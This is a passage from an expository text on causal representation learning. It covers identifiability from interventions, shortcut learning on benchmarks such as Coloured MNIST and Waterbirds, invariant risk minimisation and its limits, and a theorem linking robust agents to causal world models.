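In the plant example, the rival to the correct pair (L, P) is the independent pair (L, N). Suppose that in a second album someone has tied the plant to a stake at random angles, regardless of the lamp. This is a *perfect* intervention, which removes all influence of a variable's causes on it. The correct description fits the second album, since P no longer depends on L and nothing else has changed. In the rival description, the second coordinate is still (P − 0.6L)/0.8. It was independent of L in the first album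 but now depends on L, because P no longer varies with L to cancel the −0.6L term. A perfect intervention on that coordinate could not have created this dependence, so the rival is ruled out.

An *imperfect* intervention changes a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes. If the only difference in the second album is that a draught shakes the plant, the spread of N increases, and both descriptions fit. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), each variable in a linear setting can still be identified up to a mixture with its direct causes. N is such a mixture of P and L.

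The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues for two hidden variables makes these assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function, the same in every dataset, turns the two variables into the image without adding noise.
- The variables satisfy faithfulness, and their densities are smooth and positive everywhere.
- There are three datasets, one known to be undisturbed and one with a perfect intervention on each variable. Nobody needs to know which intervention was on which variable.
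- Each intervention really changes its mechanism: the ratio of the new density to the old one is never flat as the variable's value changes.
- The old and new mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other.

Any solution that meets these assumptions and fits all three datasets recovers the true variables and the causal graph, up to reordering and an invertible rescaling of each variable. The lamp's angle might come second in the list or be on a stretched scale, but no coordinate can mix it with the plant's lean. Since the scale is arbitrary, the representation can't predict the plant's lean in degrees after an intervention. It does preserve the strength of each causal influence, by a standard information-theoretic measure.

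With more than two variables, the corresponding theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable and knowledge of which datasets form a pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested the two-variable case on 50 simulated systems, where each "image" consisted of only two numbers. The model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted best, and only that model approximately recovered the hidden variables.

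Pairs of images offer another solution. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020), the two images in a pair share some factors but not all. If only the lamp moves between two photographs, V stays the same while A and B both change, so the rotated description no longer fits equally well. The paper proves that independent factors are identifiable from such pairs, up to reordering and rescaling, if the number of changed factors is known and the set of shared factors varies enough. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) extends the guarantee to factors linked by an unknown causal graph, using observations from before and after an intervention.

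Such pairs are hard to obtain. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that they are counterfactual, since they show the same scene with one thing different and everything else held fixed. Separate albums are easier to collect, and neighbouring video frames are a rough substitute for true pairs.

### Relying on sparse changes

Paired images help only if some factors stay the same, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts for small changes.

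Locatello and colleagues turned this hypothesis into a training signal. Their network encodes both images and measures how much each coordinate differs between them. It treats a coordinate as unchanged if the difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, and gives both images an average of their two encodings for that coordinate. To rebuild both images accurately, the network must then use the remaining coordinates to store whatever changed. Experiments with 15,000 models on five datasets showed that this method reliably produced disentangled representations, and that researchers could choose good models without labels.

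The hypothesis can also help find a graph among known variables. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prefer the graph under which the fewest mechanisms change between environments. For the street in two seasons, that graph is rain → umbrellas. They prove that this approach identifies the whole graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies the idea to biology, assuming that each experimental disturbance of a cell affects only a few hidden components.

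The signal is misleading when everything changes at once. Suppose the owner moves the lamp, shifts the vase and draws the curtains between two photographs. Unless all the differences are exactly equal, the midpoint rule will still treat at least one coordinate as unchanged and so train the network on a false assumption.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many real shifts consist of numerous small disturbances affecting every part of a distribution. Their evidence includes gene activity in 44 human tissues. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they compared how the two genes' activity varied together in one tissue and in another. The values were closely related for some pairs of tissues (an R² of 0.71) and nearly unrelated for others (0.02). A model of random, dense shifts predicts such patterns, and they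 know of no other model of distribution shift that does. If shifts are dense, an invariant representation may not exist.

This evidence is inconclusive about *hidden* mechanisms, because a change in one of them can affect many observed variables. Dimming a single lamp changes almost every pixel in an image, and a single change early in a chain of gene regulation could affect thousands of genes. Still, the hypothesis is hard to defend for datasets that differ in place, time and equipment at once.

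### Tests in a light tunnel

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, and researchers mostly test the resulting methods on synthetic images that fit the methods' assumptions. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built to provide real data with a known causal structure. One is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors.

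*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on this tunnel. The hidden variables were the five inputs set by the computer: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The physics is simple. For example, the amount of light that passes through the filters is roughly proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them. A network trained with labels could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contained enough information to identify them.

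The researchers also ran each method on a noiseless simulation of the tunnel with the same inputs. The table shows the results for two of the methods.

| | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: correlation with true inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the graph (0 is perfect) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² between inputs and their assigned coordinates (1 is perfect) | 0.09 | 0.12 |

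The contrastive method received 60,000 images, from one undisturbed setting and one intervention on each input. It did fairly well in the simulation but failed on the real images, producing very different graphs from different random starts. Since the real images differed from the simulated ones mainly in their noise, Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise.

CITRIS learns from sequences of images and labels for which input changed at each step, yet it failed even in the simulation. The third method is designed to recover the inputs that two sets of measurements have in common. It recovered the colours from the camera and light sensors, but not the filter angles from the camera and angle sensors, although the angle sensors measure those angles almost perfectly.

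For these two methods, noise cannot be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings and reproduced earlier synthetic results, but could not tell whether the cause was a false assumption or a failure of training. They left out a step that the original CITRIS work had used to choose among models, because it requires knowing the true factors, which a real user would not know.

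The test covers only how inputs become images. The researchers chose the causal relations among the inputs, so those relations automatically satisfied each method's assumptions. Success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere.

Partial scores can also mislead when hidden variables are correlated. In the windowsill example, a coordinate that contained only the lamp's angle would still have a correlation of 0.6 with the plant's lean. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) therefore proposes testing whether each learned variable measures *only* the causal variables it is supposed to.

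Results are better when the variables are given. *CDFM* (2026) pretrains a network on synthetic data to output causal graphs, and reports strong results on measured variables from a causal chamber. This suggests that much of the difficulty in the tunnel is finding the variables.

Separating groups of variables may be more practical than separating every variable. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that weaker interventions can still separate a *block* of variables from the rest. The block must contain all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions must differ enough from one another. For example, if people only ever disturbed the lamp and the plant together, a method might separate the two from the colour of the wall, but not from each other.

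They tested the approach on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. When the data met the stricter assumptions needed to separate individual joints, training without labels was about as accurate as training a specialised network with around 6,500 labelled poses. With labels for the whole dataset, that network's squared errors were 7 to 31 times smaller. In a second test, on videos that broke many of the assumptions, a designated block of coordinates predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 when the causal term was left out of training. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because without that term nothing in training favours storing the information in those coordinates. The result also doesn't show that the network separated one joint from another.

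### Concepts behind text

Text has hidden variables too, such as its topic or tense. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, asked whether a language model recovers them when it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). They assume that a set of discrete concepts, linked by any causal graph, generates both the context x and the next token. The model represents the context as a list of numbers f(x). Under certain conditions, they prove that a perfectly trained model satisfies

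f(x) ≈ A · [log p(concepts | x)] + b

The brackets contain the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts given the context, and A and b are fixed. The theorem mainly requires that the text almost determines the concepts, that the model's vectors for different tokens are varied enough, and that the probabilities of the concepts differ only slightly between certain tokens. Experiments on simulated data and on three families of language models were consistent with the theorem.

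This is weaker than the recovery up to reordering and rescaling in the earlier theorems. Suppose a text describes a lamp on the left or right and a plant leaning left or right, which makes four combinations. We could replace the second concept with whether the plant leans towards the lamp or away from it. The four combinations and their probabilities would be the same, only in a different order, and a different A would compensate for the change. We therefore cannot tell from the formula which pair of concepts is the real one, much as we could not distinguish V and L from their rotated versions using photographs.

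A can also lose information, because thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, far more than the number of dimensions of f(x) in any ordinary model. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a more usable result, that f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of log-probabilities for *individual* concepts. Thirty yes-or-no concepts would have only 60 such log-probabilities, although recovering them still requires unmixing f(x). *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds that even a perfect token predictor can leave part of its internal state undetermined, because its output layer ignores some directions in that state.

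None of these results identifies causal direction. Liu and colleagues' formula contains only the probabilities of concepts given a text, which belong to the level of association. A theory in which the lamp moves the plant can give the same probabilities as one in which the plant moves the lamp, just as the two theories of rain and umbrellas did. The theorem would hold for both.

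## Shortcuts and training for predictions that hold across environments

Recovering every hidden variable behind an image has proved difficult. A more modest aim is to predict one target using only features whose relation to it will hold in new conditions. Ordinary training instead minimises the average error on the training examples, so it favours any feature that reduces that error, including features that will not predict the target in new conditions.

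A rule that relies on such a feature is a shortcut, which scores well on ordinary tests but fails when the correlation breaks. Which correlations count as spurious depends partly on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a photograph's background, which is irrelevant to recognising a bird but relevant to guessing its habitat. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), uses a more practical criterion, calling such correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data distribution shifts.

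### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset in which the best rule for the training data is a shortcut. Coloured MNIST starts from greyscale images of handwritten digits:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour the images labelled 1 red and those labelled 0 green.
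4. Swap the colour of a random share of images. The share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

The digit's shape therefore matches the label on 75% of images in every environment. Colour matches the label on 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall, but on only 10% of the test images.

| What matches the label | Training | Test |
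|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore uses colour alone. More training data or a test on fresh images from the same environments would only confirm this rule.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy in training, so the network must also have memorised some images. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

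### Birds on the wrong background

An animal's appearance in a photograph usually comes close to determining its label, so a network could classify every training image correctly without using the background. Networks often use the background anyway, as shown by the Waterbirds benchmark from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019).

The benchmark places birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another. This gives four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The two mismatched groups are rare in the training set of 4,795 images. Average accuracy hides failures on rare groups. If 95% of images had matching backgrounds, a network that used only the background would be 95% accurate on average and always wrong on the mismatched images. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*,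 the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a model trained the ordinary way was about 98% accurate on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but only 71% accurate on the worst group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy on the rare groups for ordinary training and 83% for *Group DRO*, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to label the backgrounds as well as the birds.

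### Why training favours the easier cue

The labels in Waterbirds don't specify which part of the image to use. If several rules fit the training data well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, which is known as *simplicity bias*. Once a network has learned the background rule, it can memorise the few exceptions, and then no training error remains to make it learn to use the bird.

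Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, provide evidence of both effects. They trained networks on small image sets in which a misleading cue matched the label on 98% of images. Worst-group accuracy on new images was 2% when the cue was background brightness, 7% when it was a watermark's opacity, and 38% when it was a person's gender, which a network can infer only by combining many details of a face. The tasks also differed, so the cue may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. In most runs, the network classified every training image correctly, including those where the cue didn't match the label.

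How easy a predictor is to learn can also depend on the arbitrary scale of the data. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the target is a million times its cause, and its effect is at least a million times the target. Predicting the target from its cause requires a huge weight and predicting it from its effect requires a tiny one, so training that favours small weights will favour the effect. Architecture also matters. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted artificial cues in images and found that convolutional networks trained at low learning rates relied on the cues less completely than vision transformers (image networks built on attention). Some of the transformers ignored the real content almost entirely.

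### A theorem about an easy cue

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training can favor a shortcut even when a perfect rule exists. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number helps to predict the label without the other. The third number equals the label except on a small share r of examples, so it is an easy but imperfect cue. The remaining numbers are random noise.

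The theorem covers a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent on new examples at every step. It assumes a wide enough network, small initial weights, a small step size and large batches. It also assumes that r shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, so the share of exceptions approaches zero. Under these conditions, and for large d, the trained network is almost certain to classify nearly all ordinary examples correctly and nearly all exceptions incorrectly. The training time in the theorem is roughly how long such a network would take to learn XOR if the third number were pure noise.

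Early in training, the network's weights on the third number grow exponentially. The part of the network that could compute XOR grows at a similar percentage rate, but its initial boost is smaller by a factor of about √d. Later, the easy cue slows the learning of XOR, because gradient descent gives little weight to examples the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

A simplified, single-neuron version of their model shows the size of this effect. An example's weight is s(−m), where s is the sigmoid function and the margin m measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. At the start all margins are near zero, so every weight is about 0.5. Suppose 1% of examples are exceptions, and the easy cue has raised the margin to 3 on ordinary examples and lowered it to −3 on exceptions. Ordinary examples now have a weight of 0.047 and exceptions a weight of 0.95. The total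 push towards XOR is 0.99 × 0.047 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.056, about a ninth of its initial value of 0.5. Exceptions push against the easy cue, but the net push towards it, 0.99 × 0.047 − 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.037, is still positive, so the network keeps relying on it more.

The outcome can differ if exceptions stay common. In the simplified model, the easy cue stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − r)/r), while XOR continues to grow at the rate 2r(1 − r) log((1 − r)/r). XOR therefore eventually overtakes the cue, but takes more than four times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of the full network, when exceptions were frequent enough, some neurons came to compute XOR while others kept the easy cue, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly.

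The theorem is strong evidence that gradient descent can miss a perfect rule because an easier one is available. It covers a fixed training time, so it doesn't show that the network would never learn XOR. It also doesn't cover memorisation, because training never repeats a batch.

### Present in the network but unused

The split between neurons in those simulations suggests a cheap remedy. If a network represents both the bird and the background, someone could leave its features alone and change only how the last layer weighs them. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, has three steps:

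1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Assemble a smaller dataset with equally many images from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
3. Retrain only the last layer on this balanced dataset.

Suppose the last layer originally computes 1 × bird + 3 × background. When the layer is retrained on balanced data, the background no longer helps predict the type of bird, so its weight falls towards zero. A probe could have read the type of bird from the original network's activations, even though the background determined the answer whenever the two disagreed.

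Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set matched methods such as Group DRO. This was good evidence that a network can take a shortcut while still representing the right feature. Later studies have found limits. In the setting of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the XOR feature stays close to its small initial size, so a new last layer could make little use of it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured how much individual neurons depended on spurious features. They found that networks separate these features only partly, to a degree that varies by architecture, and concluded that the assumptions behind existing remedies are incomplete.

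Balancing the groups also doesn't protect against changes *within* a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare groups between training and testing, for example by altering the mix of bird species. Last-layer retraining did substantially worse under such changes on Coloured MNIST.

Delzer and Bender tested several remedies under harsher conditions, with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. One, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The follicle dataset in the last row is somewhat larger and less skewed than the others.

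| Task (misleading cue) | Before | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 2% | 5% | 50% | 88% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7% | 34% | 5% | 51% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38% | 36% | 39% | 52% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9% | 23% | 54% | 46% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 48% | 71% | 67% | 67% |

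Last-layer retraining did poorly except on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight. The better of the explanations Delzer and Bender suggest is that the network had already memorised the 32 images used for retraining, so its loss on them was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. Kirichenko and colleagues had advised using images that the network had not trained on. Delzer and Bender also suggest that changing only the last layer may not be enough when the cues are simple. But their version of counterfactual distillation retrained only the last layer too, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the squares from 2% to 88%, so the unchanged layers must already have encoded the brightness of the square.

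Counterfactual distillation had one advantage in the comparison, because its teacher gave it knowledge that the other methods lacked. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other methods needed group labels instead. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels semi-automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that the network relied on, but this failed completely for gender.

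Removing a feature is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this for seven classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each class, it switched off one hand-picked spurious feature, such as bird feeders for "hummingbird" or graffiti for "freight car". *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for spurious features by looking for those that influence the network's answer but rarely occur with the class in unbiased data.

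### Invariant risk minimisation

All the remedies described so far require someone to identify the misleading feature or judge individual images. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with Coloured MNIST, requires only a label showing which environment each training example came from.

Pooling the two training environments hides that colour is more reliable in one than in the other. IRM keeps them separate and searches for features for which the *same* final classifier is best in every environment. A red image has an 80% chance of having label 1 in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second, so no single classifier that uses only colour is best in both. An image with the shape associated with label 1 has a 75% chance of having that label in both environments, so the same shape-based classifier is best in both.

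Searching for such features directly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. It minimises the sum over training environments e of

R_e(Φ) + λ · [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]²

Here Φ is the network's score for an image, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor w multiplies every score. The slope is zero if making all the scores slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

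For a rule that gives red images the score c and green ones −c, the slope is c · (s(c) − p), where p is the share of images on which colour matches the label. The best score for the pooled data is c = 1.73, because s(1.73) = 0.85, which is the pooled value of p. The slopes are then 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so each contributes a penalty of 0.0075λ. The best rule based on shape has a slope of zero in both environments, but its ordinary loss is 0.56 per environment, compared with 0.42 for the colour rule. The shape rule therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

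With a suitable penalty, IRM was right on 70.8% of the training images and 66.9% of the test images. Both figures are close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would achieve, and the test accuracy is far better than the 17.1% from ordinary training.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how much this success depends on having only one misleading feature. Suppose two features of a bird photograph, background blueness and image sharpness, vary with the label. The table gives each feature's average for waterbirds. The average for landbirds is the same number with the opposite sign, and each feature has independent noise of variance 1.

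| | First environment | Second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Sharpness | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum of the two | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has exactly the same relation in both training environments. IRM therefore doesn't penalize using the sum, which lowers the loss. In the test environment, the sum's relation to the label is reversed. Adding a third training environment with averages of 2 and 1 would show that the sum's relation to the label is not stable, and no other combination of the two features would have the same relation in all three.

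Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this result, assuming that the features are Gaussian and the image is a linear function of them. If there are more environments than misleading features, any informative solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the misleading features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss uses them. Coloured MNIST has two training environments and one misleading feature, which is enough environments to meet the first condition. A collection of real photographs could easily have hundreds of misleading features and only a handful of environments.

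When the image is a non-linear function of the features, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features on images resembling the training environments, and all the features on any other image. Its penalty is almost zero because it uses only the invariant features on nearly all the training images. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a network trained in the ordinary way, and if the misleading correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. The predictor is rather contrived, and it proves only that IRM's objective permits such a solution, not that training would find one.

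IRM also failed on small variations of the original task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used its own coloured digits, with two colours per label. In one version, the two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network trained on greyscale images solved the task perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles of the features, so that colour had the stable relation to the label and shape did not. The practical penalty failed most clearly in this case. A method that detects invariance should work whichever feature is invariant, so IRM's success on the original task may depend partly on the set-up.

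### Ordinary training, carefully tuned

Predicting well in an environment that contributed no training data is called *domain generalisation*, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether these methods work under fair conditions. The two researchers, who had also worked on IRM, used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM and Group DRO, on seven image datasets. In each dataset, they held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. Every method had the same type of network and 20 random choices of training settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

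Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the state of the art on all seven datasets. It also beat the best published results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. Those gains are weaker evidence because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly used a larger network than earlier studies did. The comparison inside DomainBed does not have this problem.

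They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without looking at the test environment. For example, suppose a researcher has to choose λ for Coloured MNIST using only the two training environments. On fresh images from those environments, the colour rule scores 85% and the shape rule 75%, so using no penalty appears best. Holding out one environment doesn't help, because colour predicts the label well in both. To choose a large λ, the researcher needs either images from the test environment or a prior reason to distrust colour.

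DomainBed doesn't show that IRM's aim is misguided. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Coloured MNIST is the only one of their datasets in which the relation between image and label clearly changes with the environment. In the others, the style of the images changes, but a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well when people label images consistently, because the relation between image and label is then nearly the same everywhere.

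Researchers later tried to fix IRM. Some of their methods penalise differences in loss between environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that their own negative results also apply to these methods. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposed a version for non-linear features and again used Coloured MNIST as one of its tests.

The picture had changed little by 2026. Delzer and Bender describe the results of independent benchmarks published since DomainBed as often mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods. In their own study, which did not include IRM, nearly every remedy improved the average accuracy across groups when given the true group labels. These findings are compatible because remedies can work when someone has identified and labelled the misleading feature, or can correct the network's mistakes. There is much weaker evidence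 that a method can discover which features are misleading from environment labels alone.

Choosing settings is still hard in practice, even with group labels. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each rare group, and some methods did better with noisy group labels than with the true ones. They attribute this result to unreliable model selection. A hospital with few examples of a rare combination would have the same difficulty.

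### Invariance compared with a causal graph

When IRM works as intended, it recovers some causal knowledge. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a chain X₁ → Y → X₂, in which Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The table gives the best linear weights for predicting Y.

| Inputs | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
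|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

A model trained in the ordinary way would use both inputs and rely mostly on X₂, the effect. The only informative predictor with the same weights in both environments uses X₁, the cause. Its weight also gives the correct effect of intervening on X₁, since raising X₁ by 1 raises Y by 1.

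Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant under *every* valid intervention if and only if it uses only the target's direct causes and combines them as the target's own mechanism does. A valid intervention can change any variable other than the target, but it must not change the target's average given its direct causes. With only a few training environments, a predictor may be invariant across all of them without being causal.

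Suppose someone predicts rain in several towns from open umbrellas and late buses. It rains on 30% of days in every town, and people use umbrellas the same way, but rain delays buses more in some towns than in others. The chance of rain given open umbrellas is then 0.79 everywhere, so IRM would keep the umbrellas and discard the buses. But rain causes people to open umbrellas, so the predictor would be wrong if a film crew opened them on a dry day. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the invariant features in their own model could equally well be causes or effects of the label. They also avoid calling the other features "spurious", because a label can cause a feature even if the relation between them varies across environments, as the label causes colour in Coloured MNIST.

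Even a predictor that uses exactly the direct causes of Y contains only one mechanism from the causal model. In the chain, it gives the effect of X₁ on Y but not the effect of Y on X₂. If Y has several direct causes, the predictor does not show how they influence one another, so it cannot predict the total effect of changing a cause that also acts through another. When the input is an image, the network's score may depend on the right features even if the network does not separate them into distinct variables.

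Arjovsky and colleagues reply that machine learning rarely needs the whole causal graph, and that some important invariances don't fit into one. Their example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas in every experiment without making any of them the cause of the others. But to predict what happens when someone heats the gas, one also has to know which quantities the apparatus holds fixed. The pressure rises in a rigid container, while the volume increases under a freely moving piston.

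## Whether robustness under distribution shift requires a causal model

A predictor can stay accurate across a handful of environments without being causal, as the example of umbrellas and late buses showed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions after every change in a much wider range must have learned an approximately correct causal model. In Nastl and Hardt's study of 16 datasets, models restricted to likely causes did worse in new domains on every task. This result is compatible with the proof, because using a causal model is different from using only causal features.

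### The theorem

An *agent* here is anything that chooses between options after seeing some information, so an image classifier counts. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its choice for each thing it might see. Each choice earns a utility, which also depends on the state of the environment. The theorem has four main premises:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. A bet on the weather qualifies, but steering a car does not.
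2. The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one policy were always best, the agent would not need to know anything about those probabilities.
3. The agent can handle every *local intervention* on the environment's variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it at a value or adding 2 to it. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions.
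4. After each intervention, the agent's expected utility is at most δ below the best achievable. This shortfall is the agent's *regret*.

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. This holds for almost every decision task, in the same sense of "almost every" as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. If δ is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

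### Recovering a model from bets

Suppose a gambler looks at the umbrellas on the street and bets on "rain" or "dry", winning 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the gambler bets optimally under every intervention. An interviewer who knows the rules of the bet but nothing about the street can recover the whole causal model by asking how the gambler would bet in various situations.

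The interviewer first describes a film crew that opens every umbrella. The gambler bets on "dry", because the chance of rain is still 0.3. The interviewer then mixes in another intervention: with probability 1 − q, someone also makes it rain. The chance of rain becomes

0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

As q falls from 1, the gambler switches to "rain" when this chance reaches 0.5, which happens at q = 0.714. The interviewer can use the switching point to calculate p, the unknown chance of rain after the film crew opens the umbrellas. At that point pq + (1 − q) = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5/0.714 = 0.3.

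The probability of rain is still 0.3 if the crew closes every umbrella instead of opening it, so umbrellas have no effect on rain. A gambler who believed that umbrellas cause rain would have bet on rain as soon as the crew opened them.

To find out how rain affects umbrellas, the interviewer sets the chance of rain to r and lets people respond to the weather as usual. On seeing open umbrellas, the gambler prefers "rain" if 0.9r is greater than 0.1(1 − r), that is, if r is above 0.1. On seeing closed umbrellas, the gambler prefers "rain" only if r is above 0.9. From these switching points, the interviewer can infer that open umbrellas are nine times as likely in rain as on dry days, and that closed umbrellas are nine times as likely on dry days as in rain. Both conditions hold only if the probability of open umbrellas is 0.9 in rain and 0.1 on dry days.

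The general proof uses the same kind of switching point. It starts with the variables closest to the utility and works back along each causal path.

If the gambler is imperfect, the switching points are less exact. With a regret of up to 0.05, the first switch could come anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, which puts p between 0.26 and 0.33. That range rules out 0.79, but if umbrellas changed the chance of rain by two or three percentage points, the interviewer could miss it.

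### What the premises require

The set of interventions is enormous and includes changes to variables the agent never observes. A gambler who can handle only wetter and drier seasons must know the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but could still be wrong about the film crew. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to need less causal knowledge, but they don't work out how much less.

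The premises also come close to assuming the conclusion, because an agent that responds correctly to descriptions of interventions must know something about their effects. The proof adds that the agent's choices in a single task reveal *all* the relevant causal relations, including those between hidden variables. This is less obvious, since the best choice depends only on how each intervention affects the utility.

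The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. It implies that if the training data don't determine the causal direction, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions. For example, the umbrella table alone isn't enough to tell how an agent should bet after the film crew arrives. Unlabelled data from a new domain can sometimes reveal the direction. If someone changes how often it rains and the number of umbrellas changes too, rain must affect umbrellas.

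"Has learned" has a weak meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so someone who knows the utility function could extract the model from the agent's choices. Even a stored table of the best choices would count as having learned the model, although the person extracting it would have to do all the algebra. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a network stores or uses a causal model internally.

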